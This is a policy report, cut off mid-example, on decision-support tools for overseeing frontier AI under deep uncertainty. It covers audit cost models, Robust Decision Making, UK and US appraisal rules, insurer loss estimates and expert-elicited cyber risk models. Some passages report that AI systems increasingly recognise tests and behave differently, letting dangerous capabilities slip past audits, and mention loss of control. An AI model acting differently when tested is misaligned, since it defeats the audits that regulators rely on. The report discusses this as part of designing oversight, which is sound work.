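# Decision support tools for frontier AI oversight under model uncertainty

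## Oversight decisions and the uncertainty in the models behind them

Frontier AI oversight is the set of duties, checks and powers a government uses to supervise the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A general-purpose system can write text, produce software, analyse images and do many other jobs. Reporting duties require developers to tell an authority what they are building, how they tested it and what went wrong in use. Audits give outside assessors access to the system. Release conditions set out what a developer must show or install before customers can use the system, and powers to halt let an authority stop a release or order a recall.

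*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires independent external assessors under specified conditions, monitoring after release, and a statement of the company's reasons for going ahead. If a developer still finds the risk unacceptable after adding safeguards, it should add more, withhold the system or recall it. Elsewhere, most arrangements remain voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law.

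Whatever legal form oversight takes, officials have to decide where to set a reporting threshold, how deep an audit should go and what would justify a halt before they have conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

### What a decision tool adds

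The usual aid to such a choice is an expert's memo, which gives a judgement and some reasons for it. A decision tool (a model, scenario set or piece of software for comparing courses of action) also links each action explicitly to its outcomes. This report uses "model" in the decision-analysis sense, for the equations, rules or causal links that connect a government's actions to their outcomes. AI developers use the word for the technology under oversight, which this report calls an AI system.

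A small invented example shows the difference from a memo. Suppose a ministry is considering compulsory audits before release. An analyst might write the expected yearly loss from defective AI systems as

n × p × (1 − d) × L

where n is the number of releases in a year, p the share of releases with a serious defect, d the share of those defects that auditors catch and developers then fix, and L the loss from each defect that gets through. With 10 releases, a defect rate of 5 per cent, a catch rate of 60 per cent and a loss of £2 billion each, audits lower the expected loss from £1 billion to £400 million. If audits cost £300 million a year in fees and delay, they are worth having, and they stay worth having until the catch rate falls below 30 per cent.

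A memo could carry the same recommendation, but a sceptical official could seldom replace 60 per cent with 20 in a memo and see the recommendation change. This openness also brings a risk of false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare very different risks or to allocate resources.

### Kinds of uncertainty

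Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form everyone accepts. For example, a rule might require developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in 2025. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so systems that perform as well as those first covered will eventually fall below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that suggest efficiency triples each year but cannot rule out anything from a twofold to a sixfold gain. After two years, a developer could match the same system with a quarter of the computation at the low rate or one thirty-sixth at the high rate. To keep covering that level of performance, an official would have to lower the threshold to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the first case and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in the second.

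Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, meaning which causes it includes and how they connect. The audit formula treats the catch rate d as a fixed property of auditors. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could pass through testing unnoticed. If the most capable systems are also the best at recognising a test, the catch rate is lowest where the loss is largest. An analyst can try to compensate by entering a smaller d, but how much smaller depends on a relation between capability and detection that the formula does not contain.

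People who accept the same equations and numbers can still disagree about values, and more data would not settle that disagreement. For example, a release condition might make an AI system harder to misuse for biological weapons but also deny its help to legitimate researchers. One official might accept a higher risk in one area if risk falls by at least as much in another, a principle known in established risk management as "globally at least equivalent". Another might hold that a single unacceptable risk is enough to rule out the release. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice between these positions as an open question for frontier AI, where the harms range from financial loss and physical injury to eroded trust and violated rights, and may have no common scale.

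Doubts like these are called deep uncertainty when they cannot be reduced to an agreed calculation. RAND, the non-profit research institute where much of this work began, defines the term on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The definition applies when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the right conceptual models, the probability distributions for key variables, or how to value the outcomes.

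A power to halt an AI system that its developer uses only internally meets all three conditions. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues find that little is known about how they decide to do so. Part of the case for such a power is the possibility of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction. The parties disagree about how this would come about, have no relevant historical record for estimating how often it would happen, and weigh it differently against the harm of delaying research.

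Some questions about frontier AI are not deeply uncertain. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the record is long enough to support a forecast with stated error for the next year or two. Treating every question as deeply uncertain would mean ignoring that information.

### Forecasting first, or starting from the options

Policy analysts usually assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future and then recommend the option that does best in that future. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They say it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, it tends to lead to gridlock, because the parties argue over projections instead of solutions, or to overconfidence in an option that fails when the future turns out differently.

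Their alternative is to start with a proposed option and run a model under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. Analysts then look for the conditions that separate the runs where the option succeeds from those where it fails. The best-known version is Robust Decision Making. In the audit example, analysts would ask what would have to be true for compulsory audits to be a mistake. With the other values held fixed, the answer is a catch rate below 30 per cent.

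Terrorism insurance is an instructive case. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers in the United States dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a federal guarantee against losses from very large attacks. When renewal came up for debate in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the Act would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND's analysts let that payment vary from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters. The result depended most on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion. The analysts found that the Act would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation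 above zero, contrary to the official estimates.

Congress renewed the Act. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, but they developed the method, and the renewal alone does not show that the analysis changed any votes. An ordinary sensitivity test on the compensation assumption would also have exposed the reversal if either agency had run one. Still, the case is good evidence of how much can depend on an assumption that nobody thinks of as a forecast.

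When analysts start from the options and find the conditions under which one fails, someone still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Members of Congress, for example, had to judge how their successors would behave. But this judgement comes late in the analysis and concerns only the few conditions that could change the choice.

The reversed order still requires models. Ten thousand runs of the audit formula would never show that AI systems behave differently under test, because no setting of its parameters represents that. Varying one model's parameters addresses parameter uncertainty, but to address structural uncertainty an analyst has to build a second model with different causes.

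In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) discusses the period since about 1950, in which human activity and its effects on the planet have grown at an unprecedented rate. He argues that giving advice as predictions in such conditions can undermine trust, because both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. He recommends that experts use several models, revise them as they learn, and develop robust solutions with the people concerned. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it on frontier AI.

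*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the criticism of predict-then-act to AI companies and their regulators. Mengesha argues that parties who cannot agree on the probability of a disaster can still disclose what each would do if evidence of impending harm appeared.

The tools available to an oversight body belong to a few families, and many real tools combine them:

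- A probabilistic risk model breaks a harm into a chain of events and attaches a probability to each.
- A scenario set describes several internally consistent futures without claiming to predict any of them.
- An ensemble is a group of models, or of runs of one model under different assumptions, which analysts read together to see where the results agree and where they part.
- A stress test of options runs each course of action through many futures in search of the conditions that defeat it.

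### Why one forecast of AI progress will not do

Much of the argument about the pace of AI depends on a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues use the stricter rate of 80 per cent. Using data from 2025, they estimated that the horizon for well-specified software tasks was about 30 minutes and doubled about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, later estimated the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months.

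The gap between those two doubling times is parameter uncertainty, and it greatly changes the forecast. Starting from 30 minutes, four years of doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 58 hours, or seven working days. Doubling every 4.2 months gives nearly 1,400 hours, or about 170 working days. Neither figure translates directly into usefulness at work, because the test tasks leave out many of the difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information, and one failure in five is too many for unsupervised use in many professions.

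Both calculations also carry structural uncertainty because they assume a constant doubling time. If AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors, progress could accelerate and shorten the doubling time. A pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent. Shortages of energy, data or investment could instead lengthen the doubling time.

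The resulting range for 2030 is very wide. The OECD developed four scenarios. In the lowest, progress stalls, and AI systems can quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable, make mistakes and need substantial human help. In the middle two, progress slows or continues at the recent rate. In the highest, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. The faster doubling time reported in 2026 is evidence against a plateau having already begun in 2025, though progress could still plateau later.

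An oversight regime that suits one end of this range can fail at the other. If progress stalls, an audit at each major release may be enough, and a costly standing inspectorate would have little to do. If progress accelerates, thresholds reviewed annually could be out of date for most of the year. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) concludes that public bodies cannot rely on any single forecast, and proposes that their arrangements remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. His framework is a synthesis of other work, and he states that he has not tested it empirically.

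### The state of practice

There are many established techniques for choosing between options. Cost-benefit analysis compares expected gains and losses, decision trees lay out choices and chance events in sequence, and multi-criteria analysis scores options on several weighted objectives. Robust Decision Making has been used for climate and disaster risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed practice at each stage of risk management, judge the suitability of all these techniques for frontier AI "largely untested" and highly dependent on context. They are most doubtful about cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is high, when public goods are affected, or when harms are hard to quantify. Some companies refer to costs and benefits in their safety frameworks. Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic weighs costs and benefits when it defines its deployment standards.

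Calling the techniques "untested" means that evidence is missing, so they may or may not work. The review mainly covers organisations that develop and deploy AI systems, and it does not claim that its list of problems is complete. Because it surveys published literature, it could easily have missed a ministry's internal analysis. Mengesha notes that some government bodies already use measures of robustness in adjacent fields and suggests them as templates. Adapting them to AI will take work, because a nuclear incident or a disease outbreak falls into a recognisable category, whereas harm from AI may begin as a cyberattack and end as a laboratory biosafety failure.

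## Stating the decision before building a model

A decision tool compares only the options people put into it, using the measures they chose. Before an analyst builds anything, officials therefore need to write down who is deciding, by when, among which options, and what would count as a good result.

### The four lists

Practitioners of Robust Decision Making usually write the decision out as four lists, known by the letters XLRM:

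- X is for exogenous uncertainties, the things outside the decision-maker's control that could change how an option turns out.
- L is for policy levers, the actions the decision-maker can take.
- R is for relationships, the ways in which levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes.
- M is for measures of success, the outcomes that people care about.

The relationships, R, become the model. Each run takes one option from L and one set of assumptions from X and calculates the results in M, so M = R(L, X). Analysts need at least a draft of L, X and M before they can sensibly start on R.

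Whether something is a lever or an outside uncertainty depends on who is deciding. Export controls on computer chips, for example, are a lever for the US federal government but an outside uncertainty for the state of Illinois.

The lists also help to locate a disagreement. Uncertainty is deep when people disagree over models, probabilities or values, which correspond to R, X and M respectively. Two officials who have argued for months about audits may find that they agree on the relationships and the range of futures, and differ only over how much delay to useful products they would accept for a given fall in risk.

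### An example: options A, B and C

Suppose a government has to choose among three ways of overseeing frontier AI developers:

- **Option A:** it relies on developers' voluntary commitments.
- **Option B:** it requires yearly independent audits of large developers.
- **Option C:** it requires an audit before each major training run or release, and takes the power to halt either.

The example is invented, but each option has a counterpart in practice. Most countries are now close to option A. Illinois SB 315, which brings in audits from 2028, is the nearest legal precedent for B. The European Union's AI Act falls between B and C. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose AI. It can demand documents, evaluate an AI system itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That gives the Commission much of C's power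 to halt, but developers do not need its approval before each training run or release.

A first attempt at the four lists might look like this:

| List | Entries for the choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|
| X: outside uncertainties | Speed of AI progress; how often AI systems recognise a test and behave differently; supply of qualified auditors; rules in other countries |
| L: policy levers | Options A, B and C; which developers count as large; how much access auditors get; when the regime starts |
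| R: relationships | How audits change what developers fix; how a power to halt changes release dates and the places where developers train; how defects lead to harm |
| M: measures of success | Harm to the public, on average and in the worst cases; cost of audits; benefits lost through delay; time from first warning to effective action |

Filling in the lists requires an analyst to make choices that are not obvious from the names of the options. For example, the analyst could keep the catch rate from the earlier audit formula as an uncertain number in X, or move it to R and make it fall as AI systems become better at recognising tests. Moving it to R takes more work, but only that version of the model can show audits failing on the most capable systems.

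Timing is another example. Under B, a developer could release a new AI system the day after the auditors leave and not be audited again for a year. By then, AI systems would handle tasks about 3.3 times as long if progress follows the slower of the two doubling times given earlier, and about seven times as long if it follows the faster. The difference between B and C therefore depends heavily on the speed of progress, and a model that leaves speed out of X will tend to make the cheaper option look better than it is.

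### What official appraisal rules require

Many governments have rules for comparing options, which limit how officials can frame a decision. The UK government's main guidance is *The Green Book (2026)*, which covers public spending and the impact assessments that accompany new regulations. The current edition dates from 5 February 2026, and the government has withdrawn all earlier ones.

Analysts must explain why the government needs to act and what would happen if it did not. They draw up a long list of options and cut it to about five, dropping any that fail to meet the objectives except "business as usual", the outcome if present arrangements continue, which always stays in as the benchmark. In the example, A would probably be business as usual, B the preferred way forward and C a more ambitious version. The shortlist would still lack a "do minimum" option, one that only just meets the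 objectives. A duty to report serious incidents, with no audits, might be that option if it met them.

The UK government tells analysts to deal with uncertainty by varying the key assumptions and calculating switching values. A switching value is the point an assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. The 30 per cent catch rate in the earlier audit example is one. Analysts must also correct for optimism bias by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. These are useful checks on the numbers in a model, but an analyst can do all of them on a model that has the wrong form.

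*The AQuA Book* (2025) is the Government Analysis Function's guidance on the quality of analysis. The current edition, dated 1 July 2025, replaced one from 2015. The book separates verification, which checks that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. An analyst could verify the audit formula in a minute, but validating it would mean asking whether a fixed catch rate is good enough for a decision about AI systems that can recognise a test.

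The same guidance calls for an assumptions log. Each entry describes an assumption, gives its estimated effect and reliability, and records when and why somebody made it and who signed it off. In the terrorism insurance case, a log would have put the official assumption about uninsured owners in writing with a name beside it, and somebody might then have tested it.

Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees this work, sets out the method in Circular A-4. OMB issued a new version in November 2023 and, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, applied it to proposed rules from March 2024. It rescinded that version in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

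The 2003 text requires a formal probability analysis for rules with economic effects above $1 billion a year. Where analysts cannot put a value on some benefits, it suggests a break-even test, which calculates how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The break-even test suits frontier AI fairly well. The probability requirement is harder to meet, because a rule as demanding as option C could easily exceed that threshold, and there are no agreed probabilities for the harms that matter most.

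### Cost-benefit analysis and rare, very large harms

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. For a common harm such as road accidents, past data give fairly precise estimates of both numbers. For a disaster that has never happened, the analyst has to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss, and both are poorly known.

The expected loss may also depend on the largest loss the analyst is willing to count. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an AI incident costing more than £1 billion, a 1 per cent chance of one costing more than £10 billion, a 0.1 per cent chance of one costing more than £100 billion, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the largest loss counted then adds about £230 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total grows without limit. An analyst who stops at £10 trillion will get an estimate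 about £460 million a year higher than one who stops at £100 billion. If audits prevented two-thirds of the losses, the higher estimate would add about £307 million to their yearly benefit, enough to cover the £300 million a year they cost in the earlier example. This seemingly technical choice of where to stop could therefore decide the policy. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern, and with no record of large incidents the data cannot rule it out.

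UK government appraisals leave out some of the largest harms. The government considers effects on national security generally impossible to express in money. Its appraisals normally count costs and benefits to UK residents only, so they would miss most of the damage from a global incident. They also leave out changes in gross domestic product, on the reasonable ground that most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy. A power to halt frontier AI may be an exception, because it could prevent a disaster or reduce growth. The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, which is long for AI but could still leave out the later effects of permanent harms.

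When the main benefits have no monetary value, the UK guidance allows cost-effectiveness analysis, which identifies the cheapest way to achieve a given result. But A, B and C would give different amounts of protection, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value.

A government has a financial reason to deal with AI disasters in advance, since it would probably bear much of the cost afterwards. Trout (2024), who proposes a compulsory state insurance programme for AI developers, concedes that this reason does not apply to risks to human survival. In such a disaster, governments would be "judgment-proof", meaning that, like a bankrupt company, they could not pay for the damage.

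Officials can rely less on a single expected value. *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (Government Actuary's Department, 2026) recommends scenario analysis, stress testing and long-term modelling, which actuaries already use, to show ministers the trade-offs between strategies. But a stress test still needs some estimate of how bad each scenario would be.

### Carpenter's proposal: ask insurers what a disaster would cost

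Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argue that governments can get such estimates before any disaster occurs. Their precedent is the annual "data call" of the federal terrorism insurance programme discussed in the previous section. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how long the cloud service stays down. Insurers then estimate the losses and how these would be divided between them and the government.

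All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the programme since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. It costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. War games about AI disasters already exist, but they do not produce systematic estimates of the total loss, and insurers have the staff and habits to make such estimates. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting discipline to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters.

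The data call produces an estimate of the loss if the scenario happens, but not the probability that it will. The estimate is still useful because an official can combine it with a switching value. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. If an AI disaster would cost that much, a safeguard costing $300 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 800. If the true loss were a tenth as large, the cut would have to be 1 in 80. Officials can debate whether option C would achieve that, whereas they can do little with a bare assertion that the risk is unacceptable. But they have no track record that would let them tell a cut of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 8,000.

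Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be global and that one could set off others, so an exercise built around a single explosion might need to expand so much that it would be unrecognizable. They reply that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage, such as a pandemic or a failure of cloud services, which insurers already estimate. They also point out that people thought terrorism uninsurable in autumn 2001, yet it has a large insurance market today.

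The growth of the terrorism insurance market shows that insurers will sell cover when the federal government takes on the most extreme losses, but not that their estimates for imaginary attacks are accurate. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of checking customers' security that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. EconoFact, which publishes economic analysis for general readers, reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data.

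These doubts count more against selling AI insurance than against asking insurers for estimates. The exercise would cost a few million dollars a year and seems worth trying, provided officials treat the answers as one uncertain input to M and keep the probability question separate.

### Deliberation about what counts as success

Insurers can estimate property damage, but they have no special authority to say which benefits of AI matter or who should have them. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a way for policymakers to settle these questions through structured discussion. He starts from benefit to society, arguing that regulation focuses on AI's risks and gives too little attention to what people could gain. He offers his framework as a complement to risk assessment.

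The process has three stages, which Fourie calls spaces. In the coordinative space, participants agree on the mandate, the rules of evidence and what to do if they cannot reach consensus. In the communicative space, a wider group discusses whether an AI system would expand or restrict people's capabilities and opportunities. Their starting list is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include health, education and decent work. They rate the system's effect on each item in words, from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables", and log their arguments. In the decision space, officials apply the agreed rules, choose a course of action, and publish their reasons and any remaining disagreements.

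For the choice among A, B and C, this process would improve list M most. It could show, for example, that patients' groups and security officials want different things from a release condition, which an analyst working alone might miss. (Who should take part can be decided later in building the tool.) But verbal judgements, like an expert's memo, cannot supply list R. Fourie also expects the exercise to take a lot of time, so it is better suited to choosing a regime than to deciding on each release.

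The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which preceded the AI Act, listed six policy problems. In Fourie's reading, only one concerned the danger of missing AI's benefits, and the Commission described it mainly in terms of Europe's competitiveness. An assessment that starts from such a list will tend to favour options that reduce risk, however carefully analysts compare them.

### Leaving out the cost of acting late

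A badly framed question can also favour doing too little. The ministry considering compulsory audits can illustrate this, with new invented numbers. The expected loss from defective AI systems is £250 million this year and doubles every year. Audits would prevent 60 per cent of the loss and cost £300 million a year once running.

When the ministry should decide on audits depends on how long they take to set up. Audits would cost £300 million a year. They would prevent £150 million of losses this year, which doesn't justify the cost, and would break even next year. If audits could start immediately, the ministry would lose nothing by waiting until next year to decide. But if the ministry needs two years to pass a law and recruit auditors, a decision today puts the auditors to work in two years, when audits would prevent £600 million of an expected £1 billion loss. Deciding next year would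 mean missing that year of audits, leaving the country £300 million worse off.

Both analyses use the same loss, growth rate, catch rate and audit cost. The only change is that list R now includes the time between a decision and its effect. A sensitivity test on the original numbers would not have revealed the omission, because the model had no entry for delay. R should also include the time needed to undo a policy. If losses stopped growing at £250 million, the new audit regime would waste £150 million a year until the government repealed it.

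The same gap appears in a decision grid published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The grid comes from NTIA's *Appendix* to its report on open-weight AI systems, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a system's behaviour) anyone can download. It deals with the risk that an AI system helps someone to make a weapon. Officials find the row for how easily a person could get the materials and the column for how much expertise that person would still need, then read off the measures to consider:

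| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Access, materials or tuning | Access, materials or tuning | Access, materials or tuning | Materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Access, materials or tuning | Access, materials or tuning | Access or materials | Materials |
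| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Access, materials or tuning | Access, materials or tuning | Access or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Access | Access | No action | No action |

"Access" means restricting the release of weights and the use of closed AI systems, for specific classes of system. "Materials" means restricting the sale of specific materials. "Tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed AI system with sensitive data, such as biological data. NTIA offers the grid only to illustrate how officials might decide, and leaves specialists to set the real thresholds.

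The grid states the decision well because it ties each measure to evidence that testers could collect and needs no forecast of AI progress. But it assumes officials know which cell applies. If the materials come from a lightly regulated supplier and testers cannot tell whether a user would need a master's degree or a doctorate, the grid leaves officials to choose between restrictions and no action.

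The grid also doesn't account for time. Once a developer has published an AI system's weights, a later restriction on release cannot recall the copies people have made. Suppose testers find that a published system helps only people with doctorates, who can buy the materials from a lightly regulated supplier. An official following the grid would take no action. A year later, users have adapted the system so that it helps people with master's degrees. The options in the grid are now to restrict access or materials, but it is too late to restrict access to that system. An official who had asked at the start which measures would still work a year later might have restricted the release, or begun tightening control of the materials, while both were still possible.

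## Putting probabilities on harm

An official choosing among options needs to know both how likely a harm is and how large it would be. There are too few past incidents of most AI harms to calculate how often they occur, so a probabilistic risk model has to combine data on some of the events leading to a harm with expert judgement on the rest.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published three papers on how to estimate the probability of harm from AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reviews risk modelling techniques and how other industries use them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to cyberattacks.

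### Breaking a path to harm into stages

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, a scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The methodology paper counts 560 possible combinations, and the cyber study models nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. The researchers favoured attacks that were already common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.

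Each scenario then becomes a product of four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Attackers and attempts have separate entries because AI could draw in new attackers and also let existing ones work faster.

The chance of success usually needs the most breaking down. The cyber study takes its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a ransomware gang has to get into a company's network, spread through it and encrypt the files so that it can demand payment. It can get in with a fraudulent email (a 20 per cent chance) or through a software flaw (10 per cent). If it can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent. Once inside, it has a 40 per cent chance of spreading, and then a 30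 per cent chance of encrypting the files before anyone stops it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore 0.28 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 3.4 per cent. If trying one way in would alert the company and close off the other, the gang has to choose one, and its chance of success is at most 2.4 per cent.

Probabilities for smaller stages are easier to estimate and help show where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates the chance of "getting in" as a whole can allow for routes that nobody has listed. Experts who estimate narrow stages may also each picture a different attack, so the product of their estimates may not describe any possible attack.

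### Asking experts for estimates and ranges

The analyst next estimates the harm without AI, using incident reports, law enforcement data and case studies. To find out how much harm AI adds, the analyst needs expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists.

The best-known form is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Experts estimate separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts also discuss their first answers. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within the range.

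The questions tie risk to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. Experts assume a certain task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate the probability that attackers with full access to that system would complete a given stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which produces a curve relating test results to risk. When developers release a more capable system, an analyst can read a new risk estimate off the curve without reconvening the panel, as long as the system has not solved the hardest task.

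Expert elicitation is slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five power plants took several hundred experts and several years.

It takes less work to ask people directly for the probability of the final harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those estimates are correct, the capabilities would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year. An official could compare that number with the cost of a safeguard,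 but the estimates don't show which stage of the attack the safeguard should block.

Broader surveys can help an analyst decide what to model first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study.

### Linking the stages and sampling the ranges

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. In the cyber study, arrows lead from benchmark results to the stages of the attack, the number of attackers and the damage, and from there to yearly harm. Changing a benchmark result therefore changes the estimates that depend on it. Experts estimate the probability that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one did, so the analyst can multiply these probabilities even though the stages are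 related.

The researchers first fitted a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities they used a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage they used a PERT distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They then used Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn randomly from these curves, to carry the experts' ranges through to the total.

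In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the harm. One run might combine 40 attacks, a 2 per cent success rate and £300 million of damage per success, giving £240 million. Thousands of runs give a distribution of yearly harm. Using one expert per run preserves some of the correlation between factors, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect heavy damage.

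### What the cyber study found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, because even that required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model (LLM), five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asking it to answer as each one. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

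In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Those systems could solve 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Expected losses were higher still for an AI system that could solve all the tasks. The figures assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates.

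Losses fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those they were given for attacks without AI. Narrowing a lopsided range lowers its average, so part of the fall may come from the simulation.

In the ransomware scenario for small firms, the simulated experts could be compared directly with human experts. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'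 estimate.

The human experts were also inconsistent. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The humans also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. No data show whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to the truth.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With the two most advanced systems they tried, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

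Estimating a missing test score from similar scores is much easier than estimating the damage from an attack that has never happened. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study, so this check is not fully independent. It supports using simulated experts to fill in stage probabilities quickly, but gives little reason to rely on them to estimate the size of a disaster.

Simulated experts can also help identify bad questions. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware elicitation with simulated experts, whose answers to one question persistently differed from the humans' answers. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about what to take as given. With clearer wording, the rerun gave consistent estimates.

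### A worked example: tails and dependence

The final estimate can depend heavily on how bad the worst outcomes could be and whether the factors rise together, both of which experts find hard to judge. Suppose experts give 90 per cent intervals of 10 to 100 attacks a year, a success rate of 1 to 10 per cent, and damage of £10 million to £1 billion per successful attack. For each interval, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is lower and a 5 per cent chance that it is higher.

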